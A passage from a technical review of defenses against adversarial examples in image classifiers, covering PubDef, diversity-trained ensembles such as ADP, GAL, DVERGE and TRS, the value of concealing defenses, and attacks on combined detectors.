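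The threat model allows step 3, since the defender may know the public models. But because of this step, the models later counted as unseen in the tests had already influenced the choice of sources.

### Results on 264 attacks

For each dataset, the researchers collected 12 normal and 12 robust public models and ran 11 attack methods on each, including the momentum and translation-invariant attacks. They compared PubDef with the best white-box adversarially trained model of the same architecture. They also compared it with DVERGE and TRS, each combined with adversarial training. These two methods train the members of an ensemble to have different weaknesses. In the table, "Attacked" means accuracy under the most damaging of the 264 attacks.

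| Defense | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 attacked | ImageNet clean | ImageNet attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 0.0% | 81.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 32.8% | 63.0% | 36.2% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 87.6% | 59.6% | 6.3% | 2.1% | not trained | not trained |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% | 66.7% | 63.9% | 39.1% | not trained | not trained |
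| PubDef | 96.1% | 88.6% | 76.2% | 50.8% | 78.6% | 63.0% |

On CIFAR-10, PubDef is almost as accurate on clean images as an undefended model and about 20 points more accurate under attack than the best alternative. It does less well on CIFAR-100, where it loses 5.3 points on clean images and misclassifies almost half of the attacked ones. DVERGE failed to train properly on CIFAR-100, so its result there is not evidence about diversity. The method was designed for CIFAR-10 and is hard to train on other datasets. The researchers lacked the resources to train either ensemble on ImageNet.

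The comparison with adversarial training is fair for this attacker, but the adversarially trained models had to learn a harder task. The scores also cover one attack at a time, while the threat model allows the attacker to submit more than one image. Someone who tried several of the 264 attacks on the same photograph would succeed more often than the table shows.

PubDef was trained on only three or four of the 264 attacks. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.3% against those attacks and 88.6% against the worst of the rest. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 68.6% when the familiar PGD method was used with new source models, and to 63.0% with new methods, so unfamiliar methods were a bigger problem than unfamiliar models. The most damaging attack combined momentum with several input changes and used a public ResNet-50, the same architecture as the defended model.

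Attacks on several surrogates at once were weaker than the best attack on a single model. The researchers built three groups of four surrogates, one of each kind, and attacked each group with all 11 methods. The best of these 33 attacks left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 91.7%. However, the researchers only averaged the surrogates' output scores and left more sophisticated ensemble attacks to future work.

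### Which differences between sources matter

To find out what each source contributed, Sitawarin and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 model with one of the four left out.

| Sources | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 96.1% | 88.6% | |
| Without the normal source | 95.4% | 83.4% | −5.2 |
| Without the l∞-robust source | 95.3% | 80.6% | −8.0 |
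| Without the l2-robust source | 95.0% | 60.1% | −28.5 |
| Without the corruption-robust source | 94.9% | 56.9% | −31.7 |

When one kind of model was left out of training, the worst attack always came from that kind. Part of the drop in accuracy could have come from training against three sources instead of four, so the researchers replaced the missing source with a second model of one of the remaining kinds. The conclusion held, although the gap became noticeably smaller for the corruption-robust group. Training against 8, 12 or all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about the same amount.

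The number of sources therefore matters much less than their kind. A model trained only on the l2-robust source was over 80% accurate against attacks from l∞-robust models, but one trained only on the l∞-robust source had little robustness to attacks from l2-robust models. Training on the corruption-robust source also protected against attacks from normal models, but not the other way round. The researchers suggest that examples from the normal and l∞-robust models are in effect subsets of those from the corruption-robust and l2-robust models.

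This may explain why Tramèr and colleagues gained so little from adding a static model. All of their static models and held-out test models had standard training, so by PubDef's criteria they had only added another model of the same kind.

The choice within each kind matters too. When the researchers drew four of the 24 CIFAR-10 models at random, average accuracy under attack was 62.9%, lower than with adversarial training. Drawing one random model of each kind gave 77.3%, and the full selection rule gave 88.6%. Covering the four kinds therefore added about 14 points, and picking good representatives added another 11. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 44.0%, 44.2% and 50.8%, so nearly all of the gain came from picking the right representatives. The result about kinds of training is well supported on CIFAR-10 but much less so elsewhere.

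Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the space of possible ones. The cosine similarity between perturbations of the same image averaged 0.23 among attacks from l∞-robust models and 0.24 among attacks from l2-robust models. For three randomly chosen images, about 15 directions accounted for 90% of the variation within each of these two groups. But each group contains at most 44 attacks (four models by 11 methods), so its perturbations could span at most 44 directions. Among attacks from normal models the similarity was only 0.04, and the researchers accept that their explanation doesn't cover that group.

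Similarity is also a poor guide to which source a defender can leave out. Perturbations from l∞-robust and l2-robust models were fairly similar (0.17), but leaving out the l2-robust source still caused a 28.5-point drop. For now, a defender has to train the model and test it to find out.

Training the defended model only to differ from the public ones worked less well than training it on attacks. The researchers adapted TRS, which pushes the gradients of ensemble members apart, to push a single new model's gradients away from those of fixed public models. On CIFAR-10, the new model's accuracy was 86.1% on clean images and 49.9% under attack. The researchers conclude that pushing gradients apart is an indirect way to gain robustness against transferred attacks, and that training on the attacks themselves is more effective.

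### Attackers outside the threat model

PubDef offers no protection against an attacker who has its weights, since PGD with enough steps reduces its accuracy to 0%. Sitawarin and colleagues warn that attackers can extract the weights of a model that runs on users' devices. Weights are also a poor secret under Kerckhoffs' principle, because a leaked model would remain a good surrogate for any successor trained in the same way.

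PubDef is also vulnerable to attacks that query the model. After 1,000 queries per image with the Square attack, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for adversarial training. Adding random noise to the inputs raised PubDef's accuracy under attack to 75.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 96.1% to 92.6%, so it loses some of its original advantage once it has the protection it needs. The tests covered only perturbations limited per pixel.

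The most awkward limit, which Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge, is that a well-financed attacker could collect training data, pay people to label it or have the target label it, and train a private surrogate that gets past the defense. The researchers have also released their code, so such an attacker could train the surrogate with PubDef itself. None of the 264 attacks uses a surrogate trained with PubDef. This omission could matter a great deal, because the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost far more accuracy to attacks transferred from a copy with the same defense than to attacks from an ordinary copy.

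Two later papers suggest how effective a private surrogate can be. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes a defense against transferred attacks on speech recognition and tests it against attackers who train their own defended surrogates. Even an attacker who has the target's defense procedure, training data, architecture, initial weights and training settings gets close to a white-box attack but does not match it, because two training runs produce different models. The same reasoning should apply to PubDef, although it is a different defense for a different kind of input. The attacker may not need to copy the exact defense. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* examines purifiers, which clean an image before the classifier sees it, and finds that a simple PGD-style attack built on one purifier transfers across the whole family. This attack did better than those other researchers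 had designed specifically for purifiers.

Attack methods have also advanced since PubDef, which was tested on methods from 2022 or earlier. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) reports success rates of 96.2%, 93.3% and 89.7% on three ensemble-trained models and an average of 69.0% over nine defended settings. However, *TransferBench* (Brau et al., 2025) tested attacks that use several surrogates in 17 settings, including robust targets, and found that existing methods failed to generalise to the harder ones. No independent retest of PubDef seems to have been published, so it is unclear which result applies to it.

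*MAPE* (2026) uses adversarial examples from several substitute models to train a separate defense that removes perturbations before the image reaches the classifier. The defender can put this defense in front of a new classifier without retraining, and the paper reports good results for two classifiers not used in training.

### What concealing a defense is worth

A defender might also hope to benefit from hiding whether a model is defended. Lucas Fenaux and two colleagues examined this in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, using nine transfer attacks on 92 undefended and 89 defended models. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows error rates averaged over the nine attacks.

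| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

In one study, attackers did better when their surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. *Defense That Attacks* found, using 36 models, that adversarial examples from adversarially trained models transfer better in general. The two studies disagree about undefended targets, but both give an attacker facing a defended model a reason to start from a defended surrogate.

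Fenaux and colleagues then calculated how much it helps to know the target's status. For VNI-FGSM, a strong attack, the error rates on ImageNet were as follows.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker uses a defended surrogate and causes a 36.41% error rate. If the defender says nothing, the best strategy is to deploy an undefended model 21.53% of the time. Both surrogates then cause a 36.07% error rate, so the attacker has no reason to favour either one. Sometimes deploying an undefended model helps because it makes fewer errors than a defended one when the attacker uses a defended surrogate.

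Concealment helps the defender by 0.34 points in this example. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best method, disclosure hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. The researchers conclude that even this minimal disclosure can harm security, which is true but hardly a reason to keep defenses secret.

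The calculation also assumes that a defender who discloses must commit to a single type of model. Von Neumann's theorem implies that a defender could publish the 21.53% figure, keep only the individual draws secret, and still hold the attacker to 36.07%. The defender loses those fractions of a point by giving up the random choice.

An attacker gains far more from having a defended surrogate than from knowing for certain that the target is defended. With the best available method, allowing defended surrogates raised the error rate on defended CIFAR-10 models from 16.89% to 29.47%. Fenaux and colleagues therefore advise researchers to include defended surrogates in their tests, as Sitawarin and colleagues had done with half of their 24 models. An attacker who doesn't know whether a target is defended can assume it is, and in the ImageNet example the best strategy is to use a defended surrogate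 about 95% of the time.

An attacker with several attempts can also find out whether the target is defended. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) reports that examples made on a mix of five normal and robust CIFAR-10 models fooled a normal target 63.5% of the time and a robust one 9.5% of the time. It suggests trying different groups of surrogates on the first few images and keeping whichever works best. With rates that far apart, a few images would usually be enough to tell which kind of target it is.

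## Training ensemble members to have different weaknesses

Ensemble adversarial training and PubDef both produce a single network. A defender can instead deploy several networks, average their output probabilities, and train them together so that an image that fools one member is unlikely to fool the rest. Averaging separately trained networks gives very little protection. In *TRS* (2021), an ensemble of separately trained networks was 94.1% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.1% accurate under transferred attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.02 of its full range.

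Between 2019 and 2021, researchers proposed four ways of making the members differ: ADP, GAL, DVERGE and TRS. These methods are appealing partly because each member could keep some weaknesses that the others don't share, so the ensemble might avoid the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. All four papers used small images and mostly small networks, and later tests with stronger attacks lowered several of the results below.

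### What an attacker can still do to members that differ

Suppose an ensemble has M members whose loss gradients all have length G and are at right angles to each other. The attacker has a budget ε for the total size of the change (an l2 budget). Spending it all on one member raises that member's loss by about εG and leaves the other losses unchanged. The attacker can also step along the sum of the gradients. That sum has length G√M, so the step raises every member's loss by

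εG² / (G√M) = εG/√M

With three members, each loss rises by 58% of what a step aimed at that member alone would achieve. This share falls to half with four members and a quarter with sixteen. To raise all three losses by the full amount, an attacker needs √3 times the budget, or about 14/255 instead of 8/255.

The defender would do better if raising one member's loss lowered another's, which requires gradients more than 90 degrees apart. But there is a limit to how far several gradients can all point away from each other. If each gradient is scaled to length 1, the squared length of their sum is M + M(M − 1)c, where c is the average cosine similarity over all pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so

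c ≥ −1/(M − 1)

Two members can have opposite gradients, with a cosine similarity of −1, but the average cosine similarity between pairs can't fall below −0.5 for three members, −0.25 for five or −0.14 for eight. At these minimums, no small step raises every member's loss at once, though the attacker may not need to raise them all. With three gradients 120 degrees apart, a small step directly away from one raises each of the other two losses half as much as a step of the same size along that member's own gradient would.

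Cosine similarity is an even weaker guide when the budget applies per pixel. For example, two members might have gradients g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 3) on a two-pixel image. Their cosine is 0, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0. An FGSM step computed on member 1 brightens both pixels by ε. It raises member 1's loss by 3ε + ε = 4ε and member 2's loss by −ε + 3ε = 2ε, so the attack transfers even though the gradients are perpendicular. An FGSM step computed on member 2 doesn't transfer to member 1. It changes the pixels by (−ε, ε), which raises member 2's loss by 4ε but lowers member 1's by 2ε. An attacker who targets both members can change the pixels by (ε/2, ε) and raise each loss by 2.5ε.

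An ensemble can be no harder to attack than one of its members, even when adversarial examples don't transfer between them at all. If member 1 relies only on the first pixel and member 2 only on the second, their loss gradients might be (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attack on either member does nothing to the other. But a per-pixel budget lets the attacker change both pixels by the full ε, which raises each member's loss as much as attacking that member alone would.

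### Different second choices

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, train members to disagree about the wrong answers while agreeing on the right one. They call the method adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP. For each training image, they take a member's output probabilities, remove the one for the correct class and scale the rest to a vector of length 1. The ensemble's diversity is the squared volume that these vectors span, which is 1 if they are all at right angles and 0 if any two are identical. The training loss is

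Σₖ L(Fₖ, y) − α · H(F̄) − β · log det(PᵀP)

where Fₖ is the output of member k, F̄ is the average output, and the columns of P are the scaled vectors. H is the entropy, which is highest when the probability is spread evenly over the classes.

For a photograph of a dog, three members might each give "dog" a probability of 0.7. The first gives 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, the second to plane, truck and cat, and the third to bird, deer and horse. The vectors of these smaller probabilities are at right angles, so the diversity is 1. Ideally, a perturbation that pushes one member towards "car" will not push the others the same way. The method is called adaptive because the split can change from image to image.

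The entropy term is necessary because the diversity term controls only the angles between the members' vectors of wrong-class probabilities, while the ordinary loss shrinks those probabilities towards zero. Pang and colleagues prove that without the entropy term, every member is certain of the correct class at the optimum, however large β is. With the settings they used for three members on CIFAR-10, their formula for the optimum implies that each member should give the correct class a probability of only about 59%.

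ADP adds little training time. Training five members took 227 seconds per pass through CIFAR-10 with ADP and 204 seconds without it. The individual members became slightly less accurate on clean images, but the ensemble's error rate fell from 6.78% to 6.56%. Under 10-step white-box PGD with ε = 0.01, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4%. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 11.7% to 18.3%. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, since the probability not assigned to the correct class is spread so thinly over the other 99 that the diversity term has little effect.

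The method's weakness is that its extra loss terms apply only to outputs on unperturbed training images, so the loss doesn't control how those outputs change when an attacker changes the pixels. Members can rank the wrong classes differently on the original image and still all misclassify it after the same small perturbation.

### Gradients that point apart

The method of Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, acts on the gradients themselves. If two members' losses rise in different directions, a perturbation that harms one is less likely to harm the other. They want to lower the highest cosine similarity among all pairs of members, but a maximum depends on one pair at a time, which makes training slow. They therefore use a smooth substitute, the gradient alignment loss (GAL):

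GAL = log Σ exp(cos(gₐ, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members

Training minimises the members' average loss plus 0.5 times the gradient alignment loss (GAL), which penalises similarity between the members' input gradients. If the three pairs in a three-member ensemble have gradient cosines of 0.5, 0 and 0, GAL puts 45% of its weight on reducing the 0.5 cosine and 27% on reducing each of the other two.

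Kariyappa and Qureshi had to replace ReLU, the usual activation function in neural networks, with a version that passes a small signal for negative inputs. ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs, which fills the gradients with zeros and leaves too little signal for training with the cosine term. They also added noisy copies of the training images so that the gradients would differ around each image as well as at the image itself.

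The tests covered only transferred attacks. The attacker knows the architecture and the training data, and builds the adversarial examples on a separately trained ensemble of five models. The table gives the accuracy of a five-member ResNet-20 ensemble on CIFAR-10 under the most damaging of five attack methods.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst attack, ε = 0.03 | Worst attack, ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
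| Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| GAL | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 87.9% | 65.9% | 30.5% |
| Both | 84.7% | 71.3% | 46.3% |

GAL is a large improvement over ordinary training. But training the members on FGSM examples from a single static model, as in ensemble adversarial training, worked better at both budgets and reduced clean accuracy by one point instead of five. Combining the methods gave the best results under attack, so the gradient term does help, particularly at the larger budget.

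Bui, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Ensemble Robustness by Collaboratively Promoting and Demoting Adversarial Robustness*, argue that aligning gradients this way is unreliable on high-dimensional data and hard to extend beyond two members. Geometry supports the second objection, since only two gradients can be fully opposed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) also support it in *DVERGE*. When they trained three members with GAL, more than 80% of adversarial examples still transferred between two of them. The training had separated one member from the other two, which still shared weaknesses.

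The point about high-dimensional data is harder to settle. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and two random directions in a space that size typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence that a defense has done anything. In the PubDef tests, perturbations made on undefended public models were nearly as unrelated as random directions, yet attacks from such models transfer easily to undefended targets. None of the four papers tested its method on images as large as a standard ImageNet photograph, which has about 150,000 values.

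### Training each member on another's misleading features

Yang and colleagues based DVERGE on the idea that separately trained networks fail together because networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same non-robust features. These are patterns in the training images that predict the label but that people can't see and small perturbations can alter. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on them, which lowers its accuracy on clean images. DVERGE lets each ensemble member keep using non-robust features but trains the members to use different ones.

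They first train all the members normally, then repeat the following steps for each batch.

1. Pick a source image, such as a ship, and a target image, such as a dog.
2. Perturb the ship until one layer of member 1 responds to it almost as it responds to the dog. A person still sees a ship, but member 1 should now classify it as a dog.
3. Do the same with each of the other members.
4. Update every member once, training it to label the images made on the *other* members as ships.

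In symbols, the perturbed image made on member j, and the loss for member i, are

x′ⱼ = argmin over z of ‖fⱼ(z) − fⱼ(x)‖², with |z − xₛ| ≤ ε

loss for member i = Σ over j ≠ i of L(Fᵢ(x′ⱼ), yₛ)

where fⱼ is the chosen layer of member j, Fᵢ is the output of member i, x is the dog, xₛ is the ship and yₛ is the label "ship". The layer changes at random from one pass through the data to the next.

Member 2 can do well on this loss without becoming robust, because it only has to ignore the patterns that make member 1 predict "dog" and can rely on other fragile patterns instead. Every member also keeps changing in response to the others, unlike the static models in ensemble adversarial training.

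An earlier version of the loss rewarded member 2 for being as wrong as possible about "dog" on these images. That reward has no upper limit, so training could diverge. Yang and colleagues instead trained member 2 to classify the images as "ship". They also dropped the separate loss on clean images, because the perturbed ship is already close to the original. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the loss with and without the clean-image term.

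Yang and colleagues trained with larger perturbations than they used in testing. They chose ε = 0.07 for ensembles of three members and 0.05 for ensembles of five or eight, because these values gave the least transfer between members, and tested with a standard budget of 0.03. Only 3–6% of the examples that fooled one member also fooled another, compared with 60–70% for ADP.

The DVERGE paper tested whole ensembles more strictly than Kariyappa and Qureshi did. Each image had 30 adversarial versions, generated on undefended surrogate ensembles, and counted as correct only if the defended ensemble classified all 30 correctly. DVERGE did better than ADP and GAL at every ensemble size, and it improved more consistently than they did as members were added.

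Yang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy was still quite low under white-box attacks and under transferred attacks with large budgets. They expected this because the method distributes weaknesses among the ensemble members without removing them. Combining the method with adversarial training gave higher clean accuracy and better resistance to transferred attacks than adversarial training alone, but lower accuracy under white-box attacks with larger budgets. They attribute this to limited capacity, since a network of fixed size that learns varied fragile features has less room for robust ones.

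### Why different gradients need smooth losses

A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of an image, so models with diverse gradients can still share weaknesses. *TRS* illustrates this with two decision boundaries, the lines where classifiers switch from one answer to another. The boundaries can be arbitrarily close together yet perpendicular almost everywhere, like two zigzags that follow the same path. The gradients then look perfectly diverse, but almost any perturbation that crosses one boundary also crosses the other.

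Smoothness prevents this. A network is β-smooth if moving a distance d changes its loss gradient by at most βd. In the earlier example, g₁ = (3, 1) has a length of about 3.2. For an attack of length 0.5 and β = 1, the gradient can change by at most 0.5, so its direction at the image remains a good guide. With β = 6, it can change by 3, nearly its whole length, so the cosine measured at the image can be very different from the cosine where the attack ends.

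*TRS* turns this into bounds on how often an attack transfers from network F to network G. For an attack that aims for a particular wrong label, transfer means that both networks classify the original correctly and both give the attacker's label to the adversarial example. The lower bound has the form

P(transfer) ≥ C − k · √(1 − S_low)

where S_low is the lowest cosine between the two loss gradients on any input. C is smaller when the networks make more mistakes on clean images and when the attack on F fails more often. As β rises, C falls and k grows, so the guarantee weakens. If the networks are smooth and their gradients are closely aligned, they must share adversarial examples.

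The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_high)/2)) − βε²)

and applies only when the denominator is positive. Here ξ_F and ξ_G are the networks' average losses on clean images, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network has on the attacker's label for any input, B is the greatest length of either gradient, and S_high is the highest cosine. The square root comes from a simple fact about angles: no step can be closer to both gradients than half the angle between them. For perpendicular gradients it equals 1/√2, the same factor as for two members in the geometry above.

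To illustrate the terms with invented figures, let each clean loss be 0.05, ℓ_min = 5, ε = 0.5 and B = √10, the length of g₁.

| Highest cosine | β | Upper bound on transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6.3% |
| 0 | 1 | 4.9% |
| −1 | 1 | 3.2% |
| 0 | 6 | 12.5% |
| 0 | 8 | 33% |
| 0 | 10 | does not apply |

In this example, turning the gradients from parallel to perpendicular lowers the bound by 1.4 points. Making the networks rougher raises it sevenfold, and further roughness makes it useless. The bounds are more useful as design advice than as guarantees for real networks. They depend on the worst input, so one image that already resembles the attacker's class can make ℓ_min tiny and the upper bound vacuous. They also assume an l2 budget, but most of the experiments limit the change to each pixel.

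The training method, transferability reduced smooth (TRS) training, adds two penalties for each pair of members:

λₐ · |cos(g_F, g_G)| + λ_b · max over |x̂ − x| ≤ δ of (‖∇L_F(x̂)‖ + ‖∇L_G(x̂)‖)

*TRS* uses two penalties. The first penalises members whose gradients are not perpendicular. It uses the absolute value of the gradients' cosine similarity because opposite gradients would mean that the members contradict each other on the image, which *TRS* regards as harmful to how they function. The second uses six steps of PGD to find the nearby point where the gradients are longest, and shortens them there. It stands in for β, which is difficult to penalise directly. On MNIST, under 50-step white-box PGD with ε = 0.15, shortening the gradients only at the training images kept 30.2% accuracy, compared with 85.1% for the full method.

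Most of the benefit comes from the smoothness penalty, which would also make a single network more robust. It resembles adversarial training, since both search near each image for a point where the network behaves badly and train against it. *TRS* also trained three-member CIFAR-10 ensembles with each penalty alone and attacked them with white-box PGD at ε = 0.02. Accuracy was 0.0% with only the cosine penalty, 13.8% with only the smoothness penalty, and 15.1% with both. The cosine penalty mattered more under the Carlini–Wagner attack, raising accuracy from 43.0% to 58.1%. That attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

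Adding TRS to adversarial training raised accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 images that the ensembles had classified correctly. Accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% under transferred attacks at ε = 0.03, and from 76.1% to 76.6% under white-box PGD at ε = 0.02. Diversity seems to add little at these budgets once the members are individually robust. MNIST is an exception at extreme budgets. Under transferred attacks at ε = 0.4, accuracy was 8.1% with adversarial training alone and 98.5% with both.

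### The four methods side by side

*TRS* also trained all four kinds of ensemble and attacked them with examples transferred from three undefended ensembles. The defense failed on an image if any of 18 attempts succeeded. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 and training time per pass through the data on one graphics card.

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
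| Ordinary | 94.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | not given |
| ADP | 91.6% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33 |
| GAL | 88.3% | 74.6% | 39.1% | 11.3% | 139 |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 83.3% | 49.8% | 14.4% | 350 |
| TRS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 65.8% | 45.5% | 1,292 |

TRS has the best accuracy at the larger budgets, but it takes almost four times as long to train as DVERGE and loses 7.4 points of clean accuracy. *TRS* calls this loss negligible, but it is close to the 7.9 points that Mądry and colleagues lost with adversarial training on a much larger network. TRS therefore gives up most of the clean-accuracy advantage that made diverse ensembles attractive. DVERGE keeps that advantage, losing only 2.2 points, but it misclassifies half of the images at the standard budget. DVERGE is better than TRS against one-step attacks (63.8% versus 44.2% accuracy under white-box FGSM at ε = 0.02) but worse against many-step attacks.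 *TRS* suggests that DVERGE mainly protects along the direction of the gradient, which is the only direction FGSM uses. Even with adversarial training added, neither method matched PubDef against attacks from public models.

The surrogates behind the table had no defense, so the figures don't cover an attacker who trains a surrogate ensemble with the same method.

Low transfer between members also doesn't guarantee that their average is right. Suppose a perturbed image of a dog makes member 1 give "car" a probability of 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, while member 2 gives "dog" 0.6 and "car" 0.4. The average is 0.675 for "car" and 0.325 for "dog", so the ensemble is wrong even though member 2 is right. Bui and colleagues designed a later variant to address this problem. They train each member to classify its own adversarial examples correctly. When another member also gets such an example right, they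 reinforce its answer. When that member gets it wrong, they train it to be as unsure as possible, so that its mistake has little effect on the average.

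## Combining different models when predictions are made

Most of the training methods in the last section average the members' output probabilities. Defenders can also combine models that were not trained to work together. There are four common rules for turning several outputs into one answer.

- **Averaging** adds up the members' probabilities for each class and picks the largest total, so one confident member can outweigh two unsure ones.
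- **Majority voting** gives each member one vote, however confident it is.
- **Rejection on disagreement** answers only when the members agree and refuses the input otherwise. Some safeguards around language models use a similar veto.
- **Random choice** draws one member for each input and uses its answer.

### Three members that each fail on 30% of attacked inputs

Suppose three members each misclassify 30% of a set of attacked images, and that members that are wrong about an image give the same wrong label. If their failures are independent, the majority is wrong whenever two or three members fail:

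3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 21.6%

If three models each misclassify 30% of the images, their failures could fall on the same images, overlap only in pairs, or never overlap. When all three fail on the same images, a majority vote is also wrong on 30% of the full set. Choosing one model at random for each image gives an expected error rate of 30% however the failures overlap.

| How the failures fall | Majority wrong | Random member wrong | Unanimous and wrong | Refused for disagreement |
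|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 21.6% | 30% | 2.7% | 63% |
| All on the same images | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0% |
| Never on the same image | 0% | 30% | 0% | 90% |
| Always two members at a time | 45% | 30% | 0% | 45% |

Voting can do worse than a single model. Rejecting inputs on which the models disagree lets few wrong answers through unless their failures coincide, but it refuses many inputs, including ordinary ones. If each of three models were wrong on an independent 5% of clean images, they would disagree on about 14% of those images.

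These percentages describe a whole set of images, but each member always gives the same answer to the same image. If an image fools two of the three members, majority voting is wrong every time someone submits it, and random choice is wrong two times in three. An attacker can exploit either rule by trying repeatedly. Against majority voting, ten independent perturbations, each with a 21.6% chance of success, would succeed at least once 91% of the time. Against random choice, an image that fools only one member would get through at least once in five submissions 87% of the time, provided the system draws a member anew each time.

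An attacker can search for a perturbation that raises several members' losses together, and one may exist even if the members fail independently on a set of ready-made attacks. The ensemble's robustness then depends on how many members a single perturbation within the budget can fool. With three members, if the attacker always fools one, voting is always right and random choice fails a third of the time. If the attacker always fools two, voting always fails and random choice fails two thirds of the time.

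### Attacking a system that refuses suspicious inputs

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defenses produces a strong one. They attacked three combinations, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of each.

Feature squeezing runs the same classifier on the original image, on a copy with fewer colour levels and on a copy smoothed with a median filter. It flags the image if any two outputs differ by more than a threshold. Reducing the colours removes small changes to many pixels, and smoothing removes large changes to a few, so each should help against attacks that the other misses. Its reported detection accuracy was 99.74% against attackers who didn't know about the defense.

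The "specialists+1" ensemble has 21 classifiers for the ten digits in MNIST. One, the generalist, is trained on all the digits, and the others are specialists trained on subsets chosen by which digits classifiers tend to confuse under attack. The ensemble is fully confident in a digit only when the generalist and every specialist trained on that digit predict it.

The last combination puts together three detectors that nobody had designed for joint use, and flags an image if any of them does. To attack it, He and colleagues turned the refusal into one more class. If F(x) are the classifier's scores and D(x) is the highest of the three detector outputs, where a positive number means "adversarial", the extra class scores

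(D(x) + 1) · max F(x)

With a top score of 8 and detector outputs of −2, −0.5 and 0.3, the extra class scores (1 + 0.3) × 8 = 10.4. This is the highest score, so the system flags the image. An ordinary attack on the combined system can search for an image that gets a wrong label other than the extra class, and so evades all three detectors at once.

The attacks on the combined defenses succeeded on every image. The table gives the average l2 norm of the perturbations, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

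| Combination | Dataset | No defense | Strongest part alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | not given | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

He et al. describe all of these perturbations as small. That is clearly true on CIFAR-10, where a perturbation of 0.601 is equivalent to changing every value by less than 3 steps out of 255. It is harder to accept on MNIST, where 4.76 is equivalent to changing every pixel by 17% of its range. Feature squeezing did make attacks on MNIST more visible, but most of that effect came from colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 the combination appears weaker than one of its parts, which is odd because an image that fools the combination should nearly always fool each part too. This is probably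 because the attack on colour reduction had no gradient through the rounding step and relied on random restarts, so it missed smaller perturbations.

He and colleagues suspected that the three detectors added so little because the same examples fool more than one of them. The third detector estimates how unusual an image's activations are in the network's last hidden layer. It contributed almost nothing, and examples built against either of the two trained detectors fooled it 92% or 96% of the time. The two trained detectors differed more, and examples built against one fooled the other 43% or 51% of the time, but the combination still raised the necessary perturbation only from 0.11 to 0.18.

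### Many weak defenses instead of a few

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*, accept that attackers easily get past small sets of weak defenses, and propose using many. Each weak defense transforms the image in one way, such as rotating, shifting, denoising or compressing it, and passes the result to a classifier trained on images transformed the same way. They built 72 for MNIST and 22 for CIFAR-100. A perturbation tuned to the original pixels should lose some of its effect after any one transformation, and transformations that fail against one attack may work against another.

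Ensembles of weak defenses work well against an attacker who knows only the undefended model. On CIFAR-100, under one setting of an attack that changes a few influential pixels, a randomly chosen weak defense had an error rate of 52.25% and an adversarially trained network 50.4%. Averaging the raw outputs of all 22 weak defenses reduced the error rate to 34.64%. Ensembles with mixed transformations usually did better than ensembles that used only rotations or only shifts. Meng and colleagues also drew five random ensembles at each size from 2 to 14 members. Under one version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, the error rate of the worst of the five fell from 50% to 26% as the ensembles grew.

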